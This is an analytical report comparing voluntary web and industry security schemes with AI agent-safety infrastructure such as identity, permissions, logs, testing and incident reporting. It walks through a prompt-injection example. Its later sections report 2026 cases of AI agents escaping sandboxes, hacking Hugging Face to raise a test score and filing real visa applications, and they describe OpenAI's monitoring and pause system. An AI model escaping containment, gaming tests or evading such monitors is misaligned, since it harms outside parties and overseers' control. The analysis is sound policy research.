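HTTP public key pinning, standardised in 2015, let a site tell browsers in advance which keys to accept, a remedy Laurie had found inadequate after the DigiNotar break-in. The site sent the list during a visit, so it protected only returning visitors.

A site that lost its keys, or whose certificate authority switched to a different key, locked out visitors whose browsers held the old list. It could not send them a corrected list because their browsers refused to connect. In January 2015, Chrome locked users out of the chat service Cryptocat after its certificate authority changed an intermediate certificate. Cryptocat had pinned its keys through Chrome's built-in list, so it had to wait for the next version of Chrome. An intruder who briefly controlled a site could also have pinned their own keys and locked out the owner.

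Pinning benefited a site even if no other site adopted it, but a mistake could lock visitors out, and the possible loss was large. Suppose an owner thinks the yearly chance of an attack with a false certificate is one in 100,000, and the yearly chance of a pinning mistake is one in 1,000. Pinning is then worthwhile only if the attack would do more than 100 times as much damage as the lockout. That may be true for a bank, but it isn't for most sites.

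Browser makers could not responsibly penalize sites for not pinning, because that would have forced millions of owners to take this risk. Certificate Transparency offered much of the same protection without it. Chrome dropped pinning in 2019 and Firefox followed in 2020.

### Do Not Track and a signal that companies could ignore

Do Not Track was a privacy scheme, but it relied on the same kind of cooperation between browsers and websites. The browser added a short line to each request to tell the website that the user did not want to be tracked. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, backed the idea in December 2010, and the major browsers supported it by the end of 2012.

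In February 2012, with the White House pressing for stronger privacy protection, the main American advertising alliance promised to honour browsers' Do Not Track signal by the end of the year. Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default did not express a user's choice, and the alliance told members they could ignore the signal. The alliance left the standards group in 2013, Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and the group closed in 2019 without enough support to finish the standard.

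Complying reduced companies' revenue, and there was no penalty for declining. Browser makers could not easily penalize companies that declined, because a browser can detect whether a site uses HTTPS but not what a company does with data on its own servers. Google, which makes the most popular browser, also earned most of its money from advertising.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state accusations that included ignoring these requests. This is good evidence that the earlier signal failed because ignoring it carried no penalty, not because of its technology, although one settlement can't show how many companies now comply.

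### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

The fourth failure comes from finance. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) invited the largest investment banks to accept supervision of their whole corporate groups, which Congress had given no agency the power to require. The banks needed such a supervisor to satisfy European rules, and those that accepted could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital to hold.

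*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, cites the SEC's voluntary supervision programme for banks as a warning. Banks in the programme, such as Bear Stearns, badly underestimated the risk of a fall in house prices, and the SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The SEC had to supervise the banks but could not stop them from leaving. That weakness probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because banks under compulsory supervision also failed that year.

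### Legal rules behind the successful practices

Visa and Mastercard imposed HTTPS on online merchants through contracts. The networks set conditions for each merchant's bank, which can pass the networks' fines on to the merchant or stop processing its payments. Sites that took no cards were not bound by these contracts, and few of them adopted HTTPS at the time. US law gave the card networks a reason to demand protection by limiting a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which leaves banks and merchants with most fraud losses. In 2009 Nevada wrote the networks' security standard into state law for businesses that accept cards.

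In June 2015 the White House told federal agencies to put all their public websites on HTTPS by the end of 2016. The order did not bind private firms, though it may have encouraged contractors and software suppliers. An earlier order suggests that the government's example has little effect by itself. In 2008 the White House told agencies to sign their domains with DNSSEC by the end of 2009, but most private domain owners never signed theirs. Besides the government's example, HTTPS had free certificates and pressure from browsers.

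European law has had a more direct effect on two-factor authentication. Since September 2019, EU payment rules have required banks and payment firms to check two of three things for many electronic payments: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are. Regulators gave firms until the end of 2020 to comply for online card payments, and some payments, such as certain small purchases, are exempt. A payment firm that skips a required check usually bears the loss from fraud. European authorities reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Cross-border payments are riskier anyway, so the rule probably accounts for only part of that gap.

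The FTC has no general power to prescribe security measures, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. After intruders gained administrative control of Twitter in 2009, the FTC accused the company of having misled users about its security. The final settlement, dated 11 March 2011, required outside assessments of Twitter's security every two years for a decade. Four days later, Twitter gave users the option to always use HTTPS. The settlement did not require this, and Firesheep and Facebook's similar offer are at least as likely to explain it as the settlement is, but Twitter was under government pressure at the time.

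Other FTC cases dealt with the security practices themselves. In 2014 the FTC settled with Fandango and Credit Karma, whose phone apps had turned off certificate checks. Its 2023 orders against the education company Chegg and the alcohol delivery service Drizly required multi-factor authentication. Each order came after a failure and bound one firm, so the cases affected other firms mainly by raising the expected cost of neglecting security.

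### Responsible Care and the absence of penalties

The chemical industry provides much better data on unenforced voluntary codes. Its main American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no pollution targets and members assessed their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

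King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members improved faster than other firms. They used annual reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. Large plants and some kinds of production naturally pollute more, so they estimated what a plant of a given size would emit in each sector and year:

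relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They then averaged these scores for each firm and followed the averages over time. Firms that joined were dirtier than others of their size and sector, and they improved no faster after joining. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. This test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse.

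The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half in the same decade, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look like a success. Improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it.

Later research estimated that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a drop of 69.3%, though another method put the reduction at only 0.66. The two findings can both be right, because members had more reason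 of their own to follow the safety codes. An accident can destroy the firm's own plant and ruin its reputation, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. It did not measure pollution, where certification had more room to bring improvement. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that audits do much unless failing them has serious consequences.

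Voluntary codes can also delay regulation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) traces Responsible Care to the chemical industry's poor public image. *Changing Business as Usual* describes another case, in which electric utilities that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan, and the federal environmental regulator held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

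### Nuclear peer review and the regulator behind it

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how it worked around 2010. A team of about 20, many of them on loan from other operators, inspected each site for two weeks every two years, and INPO graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 operating companies in a private meeting, and any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

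The industry's mutual insurer charged less for sites with good grades. It also required operators to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever left.

The industry's reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and over 90% in the three years to 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's contribution to this improvement is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare with, and the federal regulator tightened its own rules in the same years.

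The history of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suggests that federal authority contributed to the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although Claims Journal credits the chief executives' involvement and confidential criticism by peers instead of federal authority or fines. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including workers asleep on the job, but repeated inspections and letters did not fix them. INPO's criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down in 1987.

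The insurer's influence also depended partly on federal regulation. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, so an operator that lost its coverage would have had to replace it or break the rules.

### Private punishment or state power

These cases suggest either that voluntary adoption works when a private party can punish firms that refuse, or that it works mainly when the state supports the scheme. The table shows who could impose a penalty in each case and what the state contributed.

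| Case | Who could punish refusal | What the state contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Chrome, then Apple | Nothing direct |
| HTTPS on ordinary websites | Browser makers | Orders to its own agencies |
| Two-factor login at GitHub | GitHub | Nothing direct |
| HTTPS at online shops | Card networks | Law that put fraud losses on banks and merchants |
| Nuclear safety | Peers, the insurer and the NRC | Licences, compulsory insurance, power to close plants |
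| Two-factor checks on European payments | Regulators | A legal mandate |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | In practice, nobody | Existing pollution law |
| Do Not Track | Nobody | Encouragement |

Certificate Transparency is the best evidence that private pressure can be enough. Without help from any regulator, Google forced certificate authorities in many countries to log their certificates and drove Symantec out of the business. Even if large American firms always act with some fear of regulation, so that no case is purely private, that general fear was not enough to make Do Not Track succeed.

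The nuclear industry and the contrast between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control better support the view that voluntary schemes need the state. So does King's later summary of the research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which concludes that effective programmes need both impartial checks and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Campaign groups are private, however, so even his account does not make the state indispensable.

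State involvement without a penalty achieved little in the SEC's programme or in Do Not Track. Private enforcement also has limits. Chrome could enforce certificate logging because it could check every certificate automatically and because Google suffered when someone impersonated its sites. With Do Not Track, Google could not see violations and had no commercial reason to punish them. A state is most useful where the gatekeeper cannot see violations or has a conflict of interest.

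Neither reading explains every success. SSH and memory-safe languages spread largely because they saved their users trouble or money, while bug bounties did so largely because firms wanted information about their vulnerabilities. Nobody had to punish firms that declined to adopt these practices. When firms need outside pressure, the state can also supply it without choosing the technology. The American limit on cardholders' liability does not require encryption, but it gave banks and card networks a reason to demand it.

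## Agent-safety infrastructure and who has adopted it

Agent-safety infrastructure consists of several separate systems with different costs and beneficiaries, so AI firms have more reason to adopt some than others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines these systems as lying outside the agent. It compares training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras.

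Six parts of agent-safety infrastructure cover most of what would make agents safer to deploy: identity, permissions, records, incident reporting, outside testing, and ways to stop an agent or undo its actions. Suppose, for example, that Maria asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for no more than €700 in total. The agent's operator, an AI firm, runs it on its own computers. The agent has to deal with an airline, a hotel and Maria's bank, none of which has a contract with the operator.

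### Whose agent is this?

The airline's website receives a request for flight prices. It may come from Maria's agent, from a competitor copying prices, or from a thief with a stolen card. Programs name themselves in each request with a line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can send any name. A cryptographic signature is much better evidence:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and publishes the public one on its own website.
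2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs the request, including the airline's address and an expiry time.
3. The airline, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The airline decides whether to answer the request, slow it down or refuse it.

The IETF published a standard for signing web requests in 2024, and one of its working groups has been building on it to develop Web Bot Auth, a common scheme for agents and other bots. Use was rare at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 leading products that signed its requests. Six sent requests that looked like those of a person using Chrome.

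The signature shows which firm runs the agent but nothing about this particular agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID would hold a unique identifier and facts such as the operator's name, safety certificates and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. For the airline to trust the ID, ordinary web encryption would have to protect it from alteration on the way, and a signature would have to show that the operator issued it. To stop another agent from copying the ID, the operator would also have to tie it to the agent's own messages.

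The ID need not reveal Maria's name, which the operator could keep and disclose only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case. Such IDs are still largely a proposal. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, described the identity systems that agents depend on as "still maturing".

Signing requires little of an operator beyond keeping its keys safe, but websites that recognise its agents can also block them. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant. An operator therefore gains from signing only if websites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, and websites have little reason to do so while hardly any agents sign. Signed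 email had the same problem. For financial transactions, Chan and colleagues suggest that services still serve agents without IDs but limit how often they can make requests.

### What the agent may do and spend

Maria could give the agent her airline password, but then it could do anything she can do, and the airline could not tell the agent from her. OAuth, a standard many websites already use to connect one service to another, avoids both problems. Maria logs in on the airline's own page and approves a list of permissions, such as viewing and making bookings. The airline then issues the operator an access token, a string that stands for those permissions and usually expires. The agent sends the token with each request, and the airline checks it. Maria can cancel the token without changing her password.

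OAuth permissions are usually coarse. Permission to make bookings does not include a limit of €700, and the airline could not enforce a limit that also covers the hotel. Card networks can enforce such a limit because they see both payments, and in 2025 they began to offer schemes for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced that April, replaces Maria's card number with a token that works only for an approved agent, within limits she sets. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October, uses signed requests so that shops can tell approved shopping agents from other bots.

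Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, focuses on proof of consent. Maria signs a "mandate" stating what she wants and how much the agent may spend, and another mandate covers the final basket. If she later disputes the hotel's charge, her bank can compare the booking with what she signed. Google announced the protocol with more than 60 partners, which shows interest but not that they use it.

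Of the six parts, permissions and payment have the strongest commercial case. A developer has to do separate work for each service and payment scheme, but the agent can't finish a purchase without that work. Shops and banks, which bear most fraud losses, also gain.

### Records and incident reports

Now suppose the hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for any AI agent to add a €300 boat tour. The agent follows them, and Maria finds the charge on her statement. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is an attack called prompt injection.

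The operator's log should show which pages the agent read, which tools it used, and whether it asked Maria before paying. The hotel logs the requests it received, and the card network records the payments. An investigator would need to match these records, which is difficult without a common identifier. Chan and colleagues point out that the access tokens a hotel-booking service issues usually identify a user or device on that service only. The OpenTelemetry project, which maintains an open standard for software logs, has been adding conventions for AI agents, but these mainly help a firm read its own records.

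Operators have good reason to keep logs because their engineers need them to fix faults. They have less reason to share them. Keeping logs for a long time is also risky because they may contain passport numbers and travel plans.

An operator gains even less from reporting the incident. It can refund Maria, fix the weakness and tell nobody, while other firms' agents go on reading the hotel's page. A report to a shared body would warn those firms but could also bring the operator bad publicity and lawsuits. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press coverage, so it misses incidents that never become public.

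The most detailed official guidance so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST (the government's standards institute), NSA and CISA. It uses the new official term for AI, "super intelligence", and sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for firms that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

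The guidance covers near misses and "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Unauthorised payments can qualify. But the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. Maria's boat tour would therefore probably not count, although it might if the agent had exceeded her €700 limit without outside prompting. The agencies left a severity scale to future work, so firms that want to report incidents have no common way to rate how bad they were.

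### Testing, stopping and undoing

An outside laboratory could test Maria's agent by giving it a budget and a set of booking pages, some with hidden instructions, and counting how often it overspends or leaks data. The laboratory could then issue a certificate that the airline would find in the agent's ID. Chan and colleagues want issuers to be able to revoke certificates. They also suggest warning other agents and websites about uncertified agents, as browsers warn users about HTTP sites.

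Agents have no widely accepted certificate of this kind. Business software firms often hold general ones, such as SOC 2, which covers how a firm protects its customers' data but provides little evidence of what an agent will do on a hostile web page. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Testing takes a developer's time and money and may produce embarrassing results, while much of the benefit goes to the people and businesses that the agent deals with. If the developer chooses and pays the tester, it also has a reason to prefer an undemanding one, as Anderson noticed with security products.

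Several parties can stop the agent once it is running. Maria can press a stop button, the operator can end the session, the airline can cancel the access token, and the card network can refuse payments. Stop buttons are an ordinary product feature, since few customers would want a program they can't interrupt. But Staufer and colleagues found four products that act on their own and had no documented way to stop them. They also found that some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not just one, and that users of Comet and Browser Use could not easily intervene until the agent had finished its task.

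Undoing an action depends more on other people. Card networks already let customers dispute payments, and the airline may refund a ticket for a short time after booking, but nobody can take back a passport number that the agent has sent to a stranger. Still, Chan and colleagues point out that tools for overseeing agents and reversing their actions benefit the first firm that adopts them, even if few others do, whereas IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Of these tools, only IDs have a tipping point to reach in the model of waiting.

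### Who governs the protocols and standards

Agents connect to other software through two main protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to use outside tools and data. An airline can offer its booking system through MCP once instead of building a separate connection for every AI firm. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different firms work together, so Maria's agent could deal directly with the hotel's agent.

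Both protocols now belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google handed over A2A in 2025, and that December Anthropic contributed MCP to the foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block started by contributing projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named 49 members at launch, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents. In February the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 more members, including American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Global Payments, roughly tripling its size.

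MCP spread much faster than any of the five security practices, but it is mainly a way to connect agents to other software. Developers adopted it because it made their agents more useful. Its safety functions came later and were weaker. When MCP's developers added OAuth-based authorisation in 2025, they left it optional. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Granados picks out the three most important changes in the latest version, dated 28 July 2026. They mostly make MCP easier to run on many servers at once. One is a framework for extensions, which could in principle carry safety features too.

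Government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, was still asking basic questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as how AI agents differ from other software agents. NIST is considering existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives programs identities they can prove to one another.

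Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project doesn't yet cover outside agents from untrusted sources. The project would help a company manage its own agents, but it wouldn't help an airline decide how to handle Maria's agent. After reading the public comments, NIST warned developers against using outdated security practices and advised them to build on existing identity standards. By late October it had produced *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). None of this binds private firms, although the law firm Pillsbury says NIST's frameworks often influence what government buyers and supervisors expect.

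### What agent developers disclose

The best evidence of adoption is the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that were widely searched for or came from large or prominent firms. Twelve were chat assistants, five worked mainly through a browser and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents up to 31 December 2025. They did not test the products. They gave firms four weeks to correct the entries, and firms sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

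The table orders the six parts roughly from those that help the developer's own business to those that mainly help others. The last column comes from the index, and the costs and beneficiaries are estimates based on how each part works.

| Part | Main cost to the developer | Who gains most | Stage in late 2026 | Documented among 30 agents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and payment | Work to connect each service and card network | Developer, shops and banks | OAuth in wide use; card schemes announced in 2025 | 8 had built-in limits on tools; 7 business platforms let customers set safeguards |
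| Stopping and undoing | Engineering | Developer and its users | Stopping is an ordinary feature; undoing depends on other firms | 20 could be paused or stopped |
| Records | Storage and privacy risk | Developer, then anyone in a dispute | Mostly each firm's own format | 10 showed users a detailed trace |
| Identity | Risk that websites block the agent | Websites and victims of misuse | Signing standard available; IDs for single agents mostly proposed | 1 signed its requests; 7 published stable names and addresses |
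| Outside testing | Fees, delay and bad results | Users and third parties | No common certificate | 3 |
| Incident reports | Lawsuits and bad publicity | Other developers and the public | Voluntary US guidance | Not counted |

Adoption is generally lower where the developer benefits less. Permissions are an exception, partly because many business platforms leave safeguards to their customers. Twenty agents supported MCP, which has the clearest commercial use, while six supported A2A, all of them business platforms. Age could explain some of the difference in adoption, since stop buttons are much older than signed requests from agents, but outside testing is also an old idea and was nearly as rare as signing.

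The index covers eight pieces of safety information for each of 30 agents, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of those 240 entries. Safety made up 18% of the index's 1,350 entries but about 59% of its blanks. Business platforms had the most missing safety information (66%) and chat assistants the least (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight pieces, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had one each. Nine agents had published capability scores, but the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30.

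A blank means that a firm published nothing, but it may still have done the work. Business customers sometimes receive security documents privately. The index is also nearly a year old in a fast-moving market, and its figures for signed requests and payments are the most likely to be out of date. These caveats apply less to the finding on disclosure. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

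### How firms score on voluntary commitments

AI firms have also made broader safety promises that no law required. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and nine more companies later joined. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

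The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. All of them reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public safety information with the government. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all had joined a government-backed consortium, but only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks.

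Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret. Across all areas, the companies had promised to act but, with one exception, had not promised to publish proof, so the scores are better read as a minimum estimate of what they did. The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care.

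In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practices would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall was therefore in practices that at least one AI firm had already committed to. These scores rate what the frameworks promise, which may differ from what the firms do.

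More recent evidence suggests that firms have regressed in some areas. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI firms disclose about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Changes to the index's questions may explain part of the fall.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. The index's account of the companies' promises is easier to check against the documents. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or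 withdrawn pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

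## Which triggers are present for AI agents

By June 2026 several leading AI firms had weakened their promises to pause development. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More incidents followed at OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents, along with that year's new laws and promises, make it possible to check which of the triggers that spread web security also work on AI developers.

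### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Web companies acted quickly after an incident when they already had most of a remedy and stood to lose by waiting. OpenAI was in that position. It already ran its agents in sandboxes, much as Chrome does with risky code, and monitored some of them, and it could strengthen both safeguards without help from any other firm. It also had a lot to lose because its own agents had attacked another company. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe incident the company had seen.

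OpenAI changed its practices several times in the next four months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August rules, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the November rules. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports how long the September pause lasted.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI changed |
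|---|---|---|
| July | Agents hack Hugging Face | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them case by case |
| 18 August | New rules published | Paused some training for two weeks, isolated risky work more strictly and monitored more of it |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets past network restrictions and reaches a public chatbot | Paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed offline |
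| 18 November | New rules published | Trains its most advanced models without internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order |

Under the August rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

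The monitoring caught the September escape. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says the alarm was raised within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. But the escape happened 33 days after OpenAI published the rules, so the rules had not closed every way out. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that by November training also stopped automatically if monitoring detected a model on the internet.

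OpenAI wrote in August that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the September pause covered any use of the affected models with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running, so the pause delayed research but caused no immediate loss of sales.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs in July and August and found three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and froze part of its training. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another episode, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed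 to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed.

Better sandboxes make it harder for agents to get out, but they don't help a website that an agent reaches anyway. Signed requests could have identified the applications to the State Department as part of an AI company's test, if its site had checked signatures. The 2026 responses mostly strengthened controls inside developers' own systems, where one firm can act alone.

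The best-documented changes of 2026 are at the two companies whose agents had escaped. There is less evidence that firms without a public incident changed anything. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that some firms searched their records. On 29 September, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, by contrast, responded to the Snowden documents' revelations about other firms with specific promises and a deadline.

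### Costs and free shared versions

Free certificates spread HTTPS because they saved money and work, and because hosting companies could then turn it on for their customers. Some parts of agent-safety infrastructure are already free and shared, including MCP, OAuth, OpenTelemetry's record formats and the IETF's standard for signing requests. Britain's AI Security Institute has also offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since 2024.

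Free software helps much less with monitoring, which uses computing power every time an agent runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, while the overhead of Gmail's encryption was under 1%. At OpenAI's rate, a firm that spends $1 million on running agents would pay about $200,000 more to monitor them. OpenAI built this system for its most capable models, and a travel-booking agent may need much lighter checks. Still, no sponsor is likely to cover this cost for the whole industry, so reducing the computing that detectors need would help more than giving the software away.

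Incident reporting and shared test methods are better candidates for joint funding, because their costs don't grow with every action an agent takes. Firms with an interest in a secure web paid for much of Let's Encrypt, and AI developers, card networks and cloud companies have a similar interest in knowing how agents fail.

Governments could also pay for security practices. In November, the signatories of the Paris Call agreed to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols, tools and results (the text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

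### Possible gatekeepers

Chrome's requirements worked because Google could check every website automatically, could tolerate driving visitors away from some of them, and was itself harmed when someone impersonated its sites. The table lists seven kinds of firm that agents or their developers depend on.

| Possible gatekeeper | Conditions so far | What it would lose by refusing agents |
|---|---|---|
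| Website-protection services | Cloudflare recognises agents that sign their requests and lets websites block bots | Little, since its customers are the websites |
| Card networks | Mastercard and Visa have schemes for approved agents | Little while agents make few purchases |
| Large customers | Often a general security certificate, such as SOC 2 | A useful product, unless a competitor offers one |
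| Insurers | Some exclude losses caused by AI | Premiums, on a risk they can't yet price well |
| App stores | Apple makes apps ask users before sharing personal data with an outside AI service | Popular apps and a share of their sales |
| Cloud hosts | General terms of use | Some of their largest customers |
| Browsers | Nothing comparable to Chrome's HTTPS prompt | Users who want AI features |

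Website-protection services come closest to the browser's role. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its automated visits to websites, which Perplexity disputed. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from a list of verified bots and began to block the disguised traffic, immediately and without going to court. But a website can check only the information a visitor sends, and an agent that drives an ordinary browser on its user's computer looks much like the user. A signature also identifies only the agent's operator and doesn't show whether the agent will overspend.

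The card networks' conditions are also easy to avoid. A developer that stays out of their schemes loses the special payment token, but its agent can still type the customer's ordinary card number into a shop's payment page. The networks could make someone other than the customer bear the fraud losses on such purchases, much as European rules do when a payment firm skips a required check. The networks would first need a reliable way to tell when an agent had made the purchase.

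Cloud hosts have the most power over developers, because training a leading model takes a vast amount of computing, but they are also the least independent. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and all three sell AI products of their own. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for wider identity checks on customers and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A host that required such tests on its own could lose the developer to a competitor, which may be one reason Microsoft wants a law.

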